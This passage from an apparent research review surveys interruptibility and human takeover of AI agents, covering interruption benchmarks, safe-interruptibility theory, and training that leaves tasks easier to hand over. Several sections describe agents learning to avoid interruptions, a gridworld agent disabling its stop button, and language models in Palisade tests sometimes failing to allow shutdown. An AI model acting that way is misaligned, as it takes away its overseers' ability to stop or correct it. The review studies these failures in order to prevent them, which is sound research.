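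Neither experiment had a person take over an agent's task partway through, and both involved only code. Researchers could test this directly by giving programmers the 110 unfinished repositories from *Handoff Debt*, with the same four views of the earlier work, and measuring how long they took and how many repairs they completed.

### What might carry over to human successors

The four views would probably rank differently for people, who read much more slowly than models. The raw trace added about 80,000 characters to the median first prompt, or roughly 13,000 words. Someone reading 250 words a minute would need over 50 minutes to read it, longer than METR's average estimate for finishing an agent's change. Each kind of notes added fewer than 3,000 characters, which would take about two minutes to read. People would search or skim a long log, but they could miss an important test result.

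The need to rediscover earlier work is more likely to carry over to people. A person with only the files also can't see which tests the agent ran or why it changed a particular line. A record of what is already complete could keep them from redoing or spoiling it. How much time this would save is much less certain, because a model's step does not correspond to a fixed amount of human time.

The harm from a weaker model's history might also occur when an expert takes over from a poor agent. Reading the agent's explanation first could lead the expert to repeat its mistake. It may be safer to look at the task, the changed files and the test results before reading why the agent made its choices.

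Short notes can omit details a successor needs. In one task from *Handoff Debt*, successors solved the problem with the raw trace or summary notes but failed with structured notes, which left the test status unclear. If a note linked each statement to the relevant part of the log, a person could check such details without reading the rest of the log.

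## How do agents respond to being interrupted?

An agent may handle an interruption badly because it can't use what the person tells it, or because its training has given it a reason to avoid interruptions. Researchers study the first problem by interrupting agents mid-task and scoring what they do next, and the second mostly with mathematics and small simulations.

In a 2026 test of six models, the best completed 55% of web tasks after a user added a detail midway, and the weakest completed 22%. A reward-driven agent may also learn to avoid interruptions, depending on how its learning algorithm treats the actions an operator forces on it.

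### Changing a web task halfway

*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) introduces InterruptBench, which tests agents that click and type their way through websites such as a shop, a map and a forum. It uses 165 tasks from an existing benchmark and three kinds of interruption: the user supplies a missing detail (addition), corrects a mistake in the request (revision) or drops a condition (retraction). A language model wrote the requests and interruptions, and the researchers checked them by hand. Each request combined with its interruption means the same as the original task, so the original answers still apply.

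The agent first carries out the initial request without interruption. The researchers then replay the first 60% of that run, insert the user's message and let the agent continue from there. If the first run took 15 actions, the message arrives after the ninth. The website stays as the agent left it, so the agent may have to undo some of its own work.

The main measure is the share of tasks the agent completes within *k* actions of the interruption:

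$$SR(k) = \frac{\text{tasks completed within } k \text{ actions of the interruption}}{\text{all tasks}}$$

If an agent completes three of five tasks, after 4, 9 and 16 further actions, its success rate is 40% within 10 actions, written SR(10), and 60% within 20, written SR(20). In the experiments, the success rate rose quickly over roughly the first ten actions and then levelled off.

The table gives the results for additions, with success rates calculated from the paper's counts of completed tasks. The last two columns compare runs with and without the message.

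| Model | Success without the message | Success with the message | Change in actions | Change in text written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13% | 55% | −1.0 | +8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% | 44% | +0.8 | +22% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8% | 38% | 0.0 | +44% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12% | 30% | +0.2 | +20% |
| Qwen3 | 8% | 27% | +0.4 | +13% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 8% | 22% | −0.5 | +3% |

The models took about as many actions with or without the interruption but wrote more text when interrupted, so most of the extra work was reasoning about the new requirement.

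The researchers scored the runs without the message against the full request, even though the agents in those runs never received the missing detail. The gap between the two success columns therefore shows that agents use an update, but not what they lose by receiving it late. Measuring that loss would also require each agent to attempt the task with the full request from the start.

The three kinds of interruption also differ in how much the message matters. Agents that didn't receive a revision almost always failed. Opus completed 2% of these tasks without the revision and 54% with it. Agents that didn't receive a retraction did much better, because they could still reach the right answer while respecting an unnecessary condition. The retraction mainly helped agents finish sooner.

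Interruptions sometimes made agents fail. Across the six models, 105 runs in the addition test succeeded without the message, and 20 of those failed with it. Chance may explain some of these failures, since an agent doesn't always act the same way twice.

One of the map tasks shows how an agent can understand an update and still fail. The user asked the agent to compare walking and driving times to a university, then added that the trip should start from Randyland. In one run, the agent left the old starting point in the form and reported times for the wrong route, while in another it changed the starting point and recalculated the route before answering.

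Zou and colleagues also spread the missing information over up to three messages. Opus's success rate was 5% with no messages, 21% with one, 36% with two and 42% with three. Each message contained something the agent needed, so this increase doesn't show that frequent interruptions help. Opus, DeepSeek and Mistral had success rates 8 to 13 percentage points lower after three messages than after a single addition, although they had all the information in both cases. The messages also differed in type, so the comparison is only suggestive.

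### Interrupting a model while it reasons

Many language models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. In October 2025, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues, in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, cut into this reasoning on mathematics and programming problems. They used three open models (Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral Small 1.2) and interrupted each at points from 10% to 90% of the way through its usual reasoning. They found three kinds of failure:

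- **Reasoning leakage** occurred when the researchers ended the reasoning and demanded an answer. On hard problems, the models often went on reasoning inside the answer, which could become ten times its normal length. In programming tasks, the reasoning sometimes continued in the comments of the code.
- **Panic** occurred when the researchers asked a model to hurry. The model ended its reasoning almost at once, after using less than 1% of the space it had left. Accuracy on hard problems fell by up to 30%.
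- **Self-doubt** occurred when the researchers changed the problem. The model questioned whether the change was correct and carried on with the original version. Accuracy fell by up to 60% when the change came late.

Leakage matters most to an operator trying to take over, because the model hasn't really stopped. Otherwise, the models mostly behaved as an operator would hope, giving better answers when they had reasoned for longer.

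The researchers reduced self-doubt by adding a sentence, written as if by the model, saying it had verified that the update came from the user. This removed the loss on two easier sets of mathematics problems and reduced it on harder ones. But the same sentence might also make a model accept a false update. The experiment didn't test this, because every update was correct and necessary. If an agent accepts any message mid-task, a malicious website could redirect it as easily as its user could.

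These were small models, and newer ones may behave differently, but the larger models in InterruptBench also continued with outdated assumptions.

### How often people interrupt, and why

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, interrupted it in about 5% of turns (stretches of work by the agent), while experienced users did so in about 9%. Experienced users also let it act without approving each step in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for newer users. A person who approves every step can refuse a bad one, so they rarely need to interrupt. As with robots, the interruption rate depends on the supervisor's habits as well as the agent's quality.

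*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar figure from independent data, almost 18,000 coding sessions that open-source developers had agreed to share. About 69% of the data came from Claude Code. Users interrupted an agent in 4.5% of turns. In another 45.7%, about ten times as many, they waited for the agent to stop before objecting to its work, for example by correcting it or reporting a failure.

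Few interruptions of Claude Code were takeovers. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. In 32%, the person supplied missing technical information or a correction, and in 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7%, the person had received enough help to continue alone, and in another 7%, the person wanted to do the next step, such as testing the program. People therefore took over the work in roughly 14% of cases, and a person faces the full effort of resuming unfinished work only in those cases.

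Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask questions more often than people interrupted it, especially on complex tasks, while Baumann and colleagues found that agents rarely asked for clarification. Both findings could be true because people also rarely interrupt agents.

### Four ways of working with a web agent

People who step in may want to fix one thing or finish the whole task. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people who each did 20 web tasks with an agent, producing a dataset of 400 sessions called CowCorpus. Participants could pause the agent, act themselves and let it resume. They stepped in to correct errors, enforce preferences they hadn't mentioned, and get past menus or security checks the agent couldn't handle.

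For each person, the researchers measured how often and how late they intervened, how much they did themselves, and their hand-back rate. This is the share of interventions after which the agent acted again. Someone who intervened ten times and let the agent continue after six of them would have a hand-back rate of 60%. A clustering program then sorted the participants into four groups:

| Group | Interventions | Hand-back |
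|---|---|---|
| Hands-off | Very few | Rarely relevant |
| Collaborative | Selective, short and fairly early | Usual |
| Hands-on | Frequent, extensive and fairly late | Some of the time |
| Takeover | Few and late | Rare, since the person tends to finish the task |

The researchers told the program to find four groups, so these data can't show that there are exactly four types of user. The differences still matter for measurement because an agent could suit one group and frustrate another. Someone in the collaborative group needs a state in which a small fix is possible, while someone in the takeover group needs one from which they can finish the task.

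The paper leaves unclear how much of the work people did. According to its totals, people took 1,476 of about 4,200 actions (35%), but its averages per session imply only about 500 human actions (16%).

Guo and colleagues also trained models to predict, before each of the agent's actions, whether the person would step in. The best model was right 85.3% of the time, but so was a rule that always predicted no intervention, because people rarely stepped in. The F1 score is a fairer measure because it is high only if a model catches most interventions and raises few false alarms. The best model scored 0.302, compared with 0.257 for a rule that always predicted an intervention. The paper's headline improvement of 61.4% to 63.4% is the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, over the same models before training, which were right only 18% to 24% of the time. Interventions on robots were similarly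 hard to predict.

Even these rough predictions may have been useful. The researchers built an agent that asked for input only when it expected the person to step in. Its 16 users rated it 36.8% higher on average than participants had rated the earlier agent, which invited confirmation at any step. Twelve of the 16 had never used the earlier agent, so most of the comparison is between different people. The higher ratings might also come from the agent asking less often, rather than from when it asked. Comparing it with an agent that asked equally often but at random moments would separate the two explanations.

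### Preventing problems and correcting them

In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise agents on live websites under four strategies. Agents took fewer problematic actions under plan-based strategies, but these strategies did not improve as strongly how often people managed to correct a problem once it was visible.

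People's success depended partly on whether they recognised when their judgement was needed. For example, approving an agent's plan to book a train ticket may keep the agent from choosing the wrong date, but it won't alert the person when the checkout page adds an expensive extra. Developers seem to treat planning with an agent and monitoring it in real time as separate jobs. In interviews for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), they distinguished the two without being prompted.

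If a study counted only problematic actions, planning would therefore score better, and researchers could mistake better prevention for easier takeover. To test takeover itself, they could introduce the same error under every strategy and measure how well people recover from it.

### How an agent can learn to avoid interruptions

An agent that learns from reward may learn to avoid interruptions because they reduce its reward. Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) examines which learning algorithms have this problem. The following example adapts their warehouse robot, with different numbers.

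A robot at the warehouse door can stay inside and sort boxes, for a reward of 1, or go outside, which gives no reward in itself. Once outside, it can carry boxes in, for a reward of 1.5, or return empty-handed, for a reward of 0. It rains half the time, and when it does, the operator overrides the robot and makes it return.

Two standard algorithms, Sarsa and Q-learning, both keep a table of estimates $Q(s, a)$, the total reward the robot can expect after taking action *a* in state *s*. After each action, they move the estimate part of the way towards a target:

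$$\text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s', a') \qquad\qquad \text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s', b)$$

Here *r* is the reward just received, $s'$ is the new state, and γ is the weight on future reward, which we can set to 1. Sarsa uses $a'$, the action the robot takes next, while Q-learning uses the best action available, whether or not the robot takes it.

With Sarsa, the next action outside is carrying half the time and returning the other half, so the value of going out settles at

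$$0.5 \times 1.5 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.75$$

This is less than 1, so the robot learns to stay inside, where nobody interrupts it. With Q-learning, the best action outside is always carrying, which makes going out worth 1.5, so the robot learns to go out.

Suppose the Sarsa and Q-learning robots both estimate the value of going out at 1.5, and each update moves an estimate 10% of the way towards its target. On one rainy trip, the operator forces a return. Sarsa's target is then 0, so its estimate drops to 1.35. Q-learning's target is still 1.5, so its estimate doesn't change.

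The Q-learning robot obeys every override but doesn't learn to avoid the places where overrides happen. It averages a reward of 0.75 per trip, when it could have earned 1 by staying inside. Orseau and Armstrong accept the lower reward because they want the robot to learn the task as its designers specified it, without treating the operator's interruptions as part of the task.

They also show that a small change fixes Sarsa. After an override, the modified algorithm calculates its target from the action the robot's own policy would have chosen, not the one the operator forced. The value of going out then approaches 1.5, as it does with Q-learning.

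### What the guarantee requires

Orseau and Armstrong describe an interruptible policy as a mixture of two policies:

$$\pi_{\text{actual}}(a \mid s) = \theta I(s)\, \pi_{\text{override}}(a \mid s) + \big(1 - \theta I(s)\big)\, \pi(a \mid s)$$

$I(s)$ is how strongly state *s* calls for an interruption, from 0 to 1, and θ limits how often the override takes effect. In the warehouse, $I$ is 0.5 outside and 0 inside, and θ is 1. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that adding an override like this makes any policy interruptible. *Safe* interruptibility also requires the agent's own policy π to approach the one that would be best if nobody ever interrupted the agent again, even though the agent learns while the operator keeps interrupting it.

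The proof for Q-learning assumes that the number of states is finite and that the agent can get from any state to any other, which rules out a robot that can break permanently. It also assumes that rewards are bounded, that the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace, and that the agent keeps trying every action in every state while choosing at random less and less often.

An agent must keep trying every action to learn, which conflicts with an emergency stop that always works. If the operator overrode every trip outside, the robot would never carry a box and couldn't learn the value of doing so. The proof therefore lets θ, the probability that an override takes effect, start below 1 and rise towards 1 over time. In a state that always calls for an interruption, the override must therefore sometimes fail during training. That may be acceptable in a simulator, but not when a real robot could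 fall off a cliff.

The interruption must also replace the agent's action and leave the rest of the world unchanged. Suppose the operator instead switches the robot off on half of its trips outside, so that it can no longer carry anything. Those trips lead to a state worth 0, so even with Q-learning the estimated value of going out is 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.75, and the robot stays inside.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a test in which an agent crosses a small grid to reach a goal, and one square on the way has a 50% chance of holding it in place until the episode ends. The agent can take a longer route that disables the stop, which earns more reward on average. A hidden score measures whether the agent behaves as its designers want. In the researchers' tests, two widely used algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, learned to earn the visible reward but did poorly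 on the hidden scores for problems of this type.

The proof does not cover most current systems because it applies to tables of values, which neural networks only approximate. Leike and colleagues add that policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly towards higher reward, are not safely interruptible as they stand, though a simple change can sometimes fix this. Developers commonly use these methods to train language models. In shutdown tests that Palisade Research published in 2025, some language models sometimes failed to allow the shutdown even when explicitly instructed to, while others nearly always complied. These tests do not establish whether rewards during training caused the behaviour.

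### An indifferent agent has no reason to prepare

A safely interruptible agent acts as if it will not be interrupted, so it has no incentive to leave the task in a state that suits the operator.

Suppose a robot can carry a cup by a quick route along the edge of the counter or by a slower one across the middle. The quick route gives a reward of 10 if the robot finishes alone and 2 if an operator takes over halfway. The slow route gives 9 and 7. If takeovers happen on half of the trips, the slow route has the higher average reward, 8 compared with 6. But a safely interruptible robot compares only the rewards for finishing alone, 10 and 9, so it takes the quick route.

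Orseau and Armstrong raise a version of this problem at the end of their paper. If an agent knows it will be interrupted at 2 a.m. every night, its designers would want it to accept the interruption and arrange its work so that stopping does little damage. They suggest that this may require a completely different solution. Rewarding the robot for how well the operator does after a takeover would favour the slow route, but it would also make the robot's reward depend on when takeovers happen.

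## Has any system been trained to be easy to take over from?

Researchers have trained a chess engine, a language model and a simulated humanoid so that another program can continue from where they stop. In each case the second program did better than when it took over from a system with ordinary training, although some of the gains were small. None of these projects trained a policy on how well a person performed after taking over. The nearest work with people is a coding assistant that learned to stop where the programmer had a decision to make.

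Engineers have also trained policies to move legibly and to follow changed instructions, as earlier sections describe, but that training did not reward them for what happened after a takeover.

### Learning from takeovers

Policies are trained on data from takeovers much more often than they are trained to make takeovers easy. The robot-learning methods described earlier train the policy on recordings of what the operator did, so that it will need less help in future. That training does not reward the policy for leaving the operator in a good position to take over.

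In *FailPoint-X*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured what such recordings contribute. They ran one VLA model on ten kinds of simulated household task and saved the states in which it was failing. An annotator marked the short period in which each failure began, and software picked ten random moments from that period. One operator took over at each moment and finished the task. The researchers retrained the model on 2,320 of these recoveries, then restarted it from failures it had not trained on and from ordinary starting positions, with a 60-second limit.

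| Extra training | Recovery from a failure | Success from an ordinary start |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 43.9% |
| More of the original demonstrations | 22.5% | 46.2% |
| Takeovers only | 51.9% | 14.0% |
| Demonstrations and takeovers equally | 45.3% | 27.5% |

Training on takeovers more than doubled recovery but cut ordinary success by two thirds. The recovery figures come from the three easier difficulty levels, and the ordinary success figures come from all five.

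Li, Yan and colleagues attribute much of this loss to speed. People had recorded the original demonstrations with virtual-reality controllers, but the operator used a 3D mouse whose largest command was about a third the size of the fastest movements in those demonstrations. The retrained model copied the slower movements, and 73.5% of its ordinary attempts ran out of time. On tasks that both versions completed, it typically took nine seconds longer. The researchers therefore describe the loss as "not pure skill forgetting". But they did not record the model's individual movements in these tests, so they could not distinguish slow attempts from stalled ones.

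In the same data, the operator succeeded in 88.8% of takeover attempts, so a person could recover from most of these states even though the model seldom did so by itself. The figure comes from one practised operator, who had up to 90 seconds and retried failed attempts from the same moment. It also covers only the original model's failures. Having operators take over from the retrained model's failures too could show whether learning from takeovers makes a policy easier or harder to take over from.

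### A chess engine with a weak partner

The closest precedent for training a system to be easy to take over from comes from chess. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) wanted strong engines that a much weaker player could take over from at any moment. Chess engines often choose moves that work only if the following moves are just as precise, and a weak player who takes over may not find those moves.

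In their chess experiments, the strong engine was Leela, which plays at a superhuman level, and the weak player was Maia, a program that imitates people. They mostly used a version of Maia that imitates players at about the 20th percentile of an online chess site. McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, built Maia by training a network like Leela's on games between people of a given skill level to predict their next move without searching ahead. They also found that weakening an engine does not have the same effect, since stronger versions of Stockfish predicted even fairly weak players' moves better than weakened versions did.

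Each side was a team of one strong and one weak player. Before every move, a fair coin flip determined which of them played, and they could not consult each other. The researchers built three replacements for Leela as the strong player.

The tree agent adds lookahead search to Maia. It explores continuations using Maia's own predictions and evaluations, so it favours positions that turn out well when someone plays like Maia. It does not use Leela.

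The expector agent calculates what the coin might do. For each of Leela's five best moves, it considers who might play the opponents' reply and who might play its own team's next move. That gives four equally likely cases. It uses models of the other players to simulate each case, asks a fast version of Leela for the chance of winning, and picks the move with the best average:

$$\text{value of move } m = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{s} w(m, s)$$

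Here *s* is one of the four cases and *w* is the chance of winning. Suppose that after a sharp attack the team has an 80% chance of winning if the strong player moves next and 50% if Maia does. A quieter move gives 74% and 68%. The attack averages 65% and the quieter move averages 71%, so the expector plays the quieter move. Leela would attack, because it plans as if it will make every move itself.

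Of the three agents, only the attuned agent required new training. Two teams of Leela and Maia played 10,000 games with the coin, and Leela's network was then trained further on those games. If Maia tends to spoil a certain kind of winning position, the network can learn to value such positions less.

Each agent then partnered Maia against a team of Leela and another Maia. The table gives the share of points won, counting a draw as half a win.

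| Strong player | With Maia, against Leela and Maia | Alone, against Leela |
|---|---|---|
| Tree | 56.5% | 0.5% |
| Expector | 66.5% | 14.0% |
| Attuned | 55.0% | 12.5% |
| Maia itself | 7.5% | 0.0% |

All three agents beat Leela's team, even though Leela easily beat them one-on-one. The last row rules out the explanation that a weak player simply does better with a weaker partner. The agents also won in a variant called hand and brain, where the strong player names a type of piece and Maia chooses the move. The tree agent did best in this variant, with 60%.

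A change to the attuned agent's training illustrates the trade-off between individual strength and team performance. When the network learned only from Leela's moves and not Maia's, using a larger set of 40,000 games, it scored 36.5% alone against Leela but only 52% in the team game.

### Helping a partner and tricking an opponent

To find out where the advantage came from, Hamade and colleagues measured how much each move lowered the team's chance of winning. The expector's moves lowered it by an average of 1.37 percentage points, compared with 1.16 for Leela's. But the expector's partner lowered it by only 3.37 points per move, compared with 4.21 for Leela's partner. Since each player makes about half of the team's moves, the expector's team lost about 2.4 points per move and Leela's about 2.7.

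Some of this difference came from tricking the weak opponent. The opposing Maia lost 1.38 points more when it moved straight after the expector than when it moved after the expector's weak partner. One version of the expector looked only one move ahead, so it could set traps but not prepare for its partner's turn. It won 62.5%, compared with 57.0% for a version that aimed only to help its partner.

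The 57.0% is the more relevant figure for takeovers in a kitchen or a car, where the operator has no opponent to trick. The evidence for training is weaker still. The attuned agent had no measurable effect on its partner's next move. But the Maia on its side made smaller mistakes than the opposing Maia even when neither strong player had just moved, which suggests that the agent steered the game towards suitable positions over many moves. That comparison can't show whether the positions were easier for the agent's partner or harder for the opponent.

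The benefit also depended on the partner. With a version of Maia that imitates stronger players, the expector's score fell to 53.0% and the tree agent's to 41.5%. The researchers suspect that the agents were setting traps the stronger Maia did not fall for. With 23 models that each imitated a particular person, the expector won a median of 53.3%, and its lead was statistically significant for 18 of them. But when the partner was a weakened version of Stockfish, about as strong as the original Maia but very different in style, the expector and the attuned agent both scored 44.0%. A robot policy tuned to one operator's habits might likewise be harder for another operator to take over from.

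Chess removes much of what makes a real takeover difficult. Maia gets the whole board as input and needs no time to reorient itself, so the experiment tests the quality of the position but not the difficulty of getting oriented. The position also stays the same while a player decides. Because a coin flip determines who plays each move, Maia plays an average of only two of its team's moves in a row before its partner returns, whereas an operator may have to finish the task alone.

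Hamade and colleagues left tests with human players to future work, and the closest later studies did not run them. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025), people ranging from beginners to strong club players played hand and brain, but their partner was an ordinary Maia. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) tests whether Maia still plays like a person when it shares a game with Leela, which leads to positions that people at Maia's level would rarely reach. Maia still showed most of the human biases examined, which gives some support to using it as a stand-in for human players.

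### Reasoning that another model can finish

Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, applied a similar idea to language models that solve mathematics problems. The usual method rewards a model when its final answer is correct. They also cut off the model's written reasoning at a random point, between 30% and 90% of the way through, and had a smaller model continue from there. The smaller model did not learn during training. Leaving aside a small term for correct formatting, the reward was

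$$R = 0.1 \times \text{own answer correct} + 1.0 \times \text{successor's answer correct}$$

where each term is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that solved the problem but left unusable reasoning earned 0.1, while one that failed but left enough for its successor to succeed earned 1.

After this training, the successor solved more problems than after the usual training, wherever the researchers cut off the first model's reasoning. The first model improved slightly too, from 76.2% to 77.0% on the main test and from 11.6% to 14.8% on harder competition problems. With the usual training, the successor's success rate fell late in training while the first model's accuracy stayed stable. Rewarding a system only for its own results may therefore make its unfinished work harder to continue, and this would not show up in its ordinary scores.

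The choice of successor also mattered here. With a successor from a different model family, the first model's accuracy on the main test was 74.0%, lower than with the usual training. When the researchers trained a Llama model instead of a Qwen one, accuracy on a single attempt fell from 50.0% to 45.0%, but the accuracy of the most common answer among 64 attempts rose from 59.8% to 63.4%.

The successor may answer correctly even if the inherited reasoning didn't help. It may be able to solve the problem unaided, and *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) reports that models did well on one set of questions without any of the earlier reasoning. If the reasoning is cut off late, the first model may also have written down its answer, and the successor could copy it. Subtracting the successor's success rate when it receives no reasoning would correct for the first problem but not the second.

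### Intervenability as a training term

These experiments score the successor's success at the end of an attempt. Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, instead wrote the value of a human correction as a formula that a network can optimise directly. In their main example, a doctor uses a program to diagnose chest X-rays. If the program has missed fluid in the lungs, the doctor should be able to say so and get a better diagnosis.

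An ordinary network has no single value for "fluid in the lungs" that a doctor can correct, so the researchers train a small extra network, called a probe, to read such concepts from the main network's internal activity. When the doctor corrects a concept, the software looks for the smallest change to the main network's activity that makes the probe's reading agree with the doctor. The rest of the network then computes a new diagnosis from the changed activity.

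They define intervenability as the average fall in prediction error after such a correction:

$$\text{intervenability} = \mathbb{E}\big[L_{\text{before}} - L_{\text{after}}\big]$$

*L* is the prediction loss, which is larger when the network gives the right answer a lower probability. A common choice is the negative logarithm of that probability. With this loss, a correction that raises the probability of the right diagnosis from 40% to 80% reduces the loss from 0.92 to 0.22, so the intervenability is 0.69 (calculated from the unrounded losses).

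A network could also raise this number by getting worse. If its unaided probability dropped to 20% and the corrected one stayed at 80%, intervenability would double to 1.39. The gain from a takeover, defined in the first section, has the same weakness. Laguna and colleagues therefore train the network to reduce a weighted sum of both losses:

$$(1-\beta)\,L_{\text{before}} + \beta\,L_{\text{after}}$$

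The weight β sets how much the corrected prediction counts. At β = 0.5, the sum is 0.57 for the original network and 0.92 for the one that got worse, so training no longer favours the worse one. To save computation, the researchers concentrate on β = 1 and adjust only the part of the network after the change. When β = 1, the loss does not directly reward the unaided prediction.

This training reportedly made corrections considerably more effective and often made the network's predicted probabilities more accurate. On chest X-rays, ordinary networks trained this way responded better to corrections than networks built around such concepts from the start. Programs supplied the corrections from labelled data, so the experiments did not measure how well doctors would do.

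The method works because each case is a single prediction. The doctor's correction changes one diagnosis and has no effect on the next X-ray. The software can also calculate exactly how a small change to the network would alter the loss. In a takeover, the policy's earlier actions have already determined the state, and the result depends on everything the operator does next. The software can't calculate how a small change to the policy would alter the operator's actions, so a similar training term would need a model of the operator or a method that learns from trial and reward.

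### Ending where the next policy can begin

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning in *LHM-Humanoid* to train a simulated humanoid to tidy rooms. The humanoid had to carry one object to its place and then fetch another, without a reset in between. It often finished the first task off balance or tangled up with the object it had just put down, and the policy that took over could not continue.

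The researchers first trained a policy to carry single objects, then gave it an extra reward for stepping away once the object was in place:

$$r = w\,\big(1 - e^{-k\,d_{\text{body}}}\big) + (1-w)\,\big(1 - e^{-k\,d_{\text{hand}}}\big)$$

The *d* terms are the distances from the object to the body and to the nearer hand, *k* sets how quickly the reward grows, and *w* divides the reward between the two distances. Each part reaches its maximum once its distance passes a limit, so the humanoid gains nothing by moving farther away. The reward is zero until the object is close to its goal, which keeps the policy from dropping the object early. Training everything together from the start failed, with only 10% of first objects reaching their places.

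With the reward, the humanoid placed both objects in 72.4% of episodes, compared with 56.2% without it. Success in placing the first object rose from 81.1% to 88.8%, and when that object was in place, the next policy succeeded 81.5% of the time instead of 69.3%. If only the next policy's success rate had improved, the overall rate would have been 0.811 × 0.815, or about 66%. So roughly ten of the 16 points came from the next policy succeeding more often, and the rest came from placing the first object more often.

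This is the clearest case of a physical policy that learned to leave a good state for its successor, but it differs from a human takeover in two ways. Control passed after the first policy finished its job, not during it, and the second policy trained on the states the first one produced, so the two had adapted to each other. The reward measured distance from an object, not how well the successor did. Distance was a good substitute for the successor's performance here because the researchers already knew what was going wrong.

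### Preserving the person's influence

Another approach rewards a system for how much a person can still affect what happens. Researchers call this quantity empowerment, and its usual definition is

$$\text{empowerment}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(a; s')$$

where *a* is the person's action or sequence of actions from state *s*, *s′* is the state that results, and *I* is mutual information, which measures how much the action reveals about the result. The maximum is over all the ways the person could choose between actions. Suppose an operator can push a robot arm in four directions. If each push takes the arm to a different place, empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If the policy has wedged the arm into a corner and only one push moves it, there are two possible results and empowerment is 1 bit.

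An assistant can increase this number without knowing what the person wants, which would suit a policy that can't predict why an operator will step in. But not every option is useful. An operator holding a full cup over the floor has many options, but most end in a spill. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) proposes a version that focuses on the states a person may want to reach. Most early experiments of this kind used simple grid worlds or video games.

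Ellis, Myers and colleagues applied the idea to a coding assistant that suggests how a program should continue in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025). They reasoned that programmers have little influence while typing predictable code, so the assistant should write that part and stop when a real choice comes up. They cut human-written programs at random points and used a language model to estimate how predictable the next words were. The assistant learned to write the longest continuation whose overall probability stayed above a threshold.

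Suppose the next four words have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.3, and the threshold is 0.5. The overall probability falls from 0.90 to 0.81, then 0.77, then 0.23, so the assistant learns to write three words and leave the fourth to the programmer.

In a study with 18 people, 78% preferred this assistant to a strong alternative. They accepted its suggestions 31% more often and deleted 26% less of the text they had accepted. In tests where a language model simulated the programmer, the success rate on difficult problems was nearly three times as high with this assistant as with one trained by ordinary imitation.

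This study comes closest to training a system to give way to people, but the programmers were in control throughout. It therefore shows that the assistant stopped at better places, but not that someone could take over a half-finished task more easily. Suggestions that end early may also simply be quicker to check.

Helping one person keep their options can take options away from someone else. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) describes assistants that, while serving their user, reduced a bystander's influence so that the bystander's actions made no difference to the result. For example, a kitchen robot arm that keeps the counter clear for its operator might block another cook. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes a reward that balances power between people and over time. To calculate that reward, a robot would need a model of the world that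 includes people's likely behaviour, and the paper leaves open how to train one.

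## How could a takeover score be built into training, and how could it fail?

The simplest way to train a policy to be easy to take over from is to stop it at random. In a share *p* of training episodes, the software stops the policy partway and an operator, or a program that imitates one, finishes the task. The policy earns the reward for the final result, whoever finishes. Its average score is

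$$\text{score} = (1-p)\,J_{\text{solo}} + p\,J_{\text{takeover}}$$

where $J_{\text{solo}}$ is the success rate when the policy finishes alone and $J_{\text{takeover}}$ is the success rate when the operator finishes. The coin-flip chess games in the last section used a version of this idea.

Suppose policy A succeeds 95% of the time alone and 40% after a takeover, while policy B succeeds 92% of the time alone and 75% after a takeover. With a takeover probability of *p* = 0.2, A scores 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.84, and B scores 0.8 × 0.92 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.886. The two scores are equal when 0.95 − 0.55*p* = 0.92 − 0.17*p*, so B scores higher whenever *p* exceeds 0.03/0.38, or about 0.079.

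Which policy scores higher therefore depends on *p*. If people take over in only 2% of real episodes, A completes more tasks overall (93.9% compared with 91.7%). A designer might still set *p* at 0.2, using it to reflect how much takeovers matter rather than how often they happen, because a failed takeover does more damage than an ordinary failure.

### Adding other measures

Success after a takeover gives the policy only one piece of feedback per episode. A designer could add the other measures from earlier sections:

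$$\text{score} = w_1 J_{\text{takeover}} + w_2\,\text{legibility} + w_3\,\text{correction uptake} - w_4\,\text{entry cost}$$

Each added term has a problem. A cold operator's success rate already includes the entry cost, so subtracting the entry cost counts it twice. The policy could reduce entry cost by handing over in states so bad that even a warm operator fails. Correction uptake can be too high, so the score should reward uptake that is close to a target rather than as high as possible. The weight on legibility would be a guess, since Wang and colleagues found no evidence that legible motion improved people's corrections.

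A weighted sum can also hide a failure. Suppose one policy scores 0.8 on each of success, legibility and uptake, while another scores 1.0, 1.0 and 0.4. With equal weights, both average 0.8, but the second responds poorly to corrections.

A composite score can hide large differences in its components. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, averaged six measures of how closely language models imitate human customers. GPT-5.1 and Llama-4-Maverick had almost the same overall score, 73.5 and 73.7 out of 100, but they scored 88.1 and 66.6 on how closely their reactions to errors matched people's. The researchers therefore also report each measure separately.

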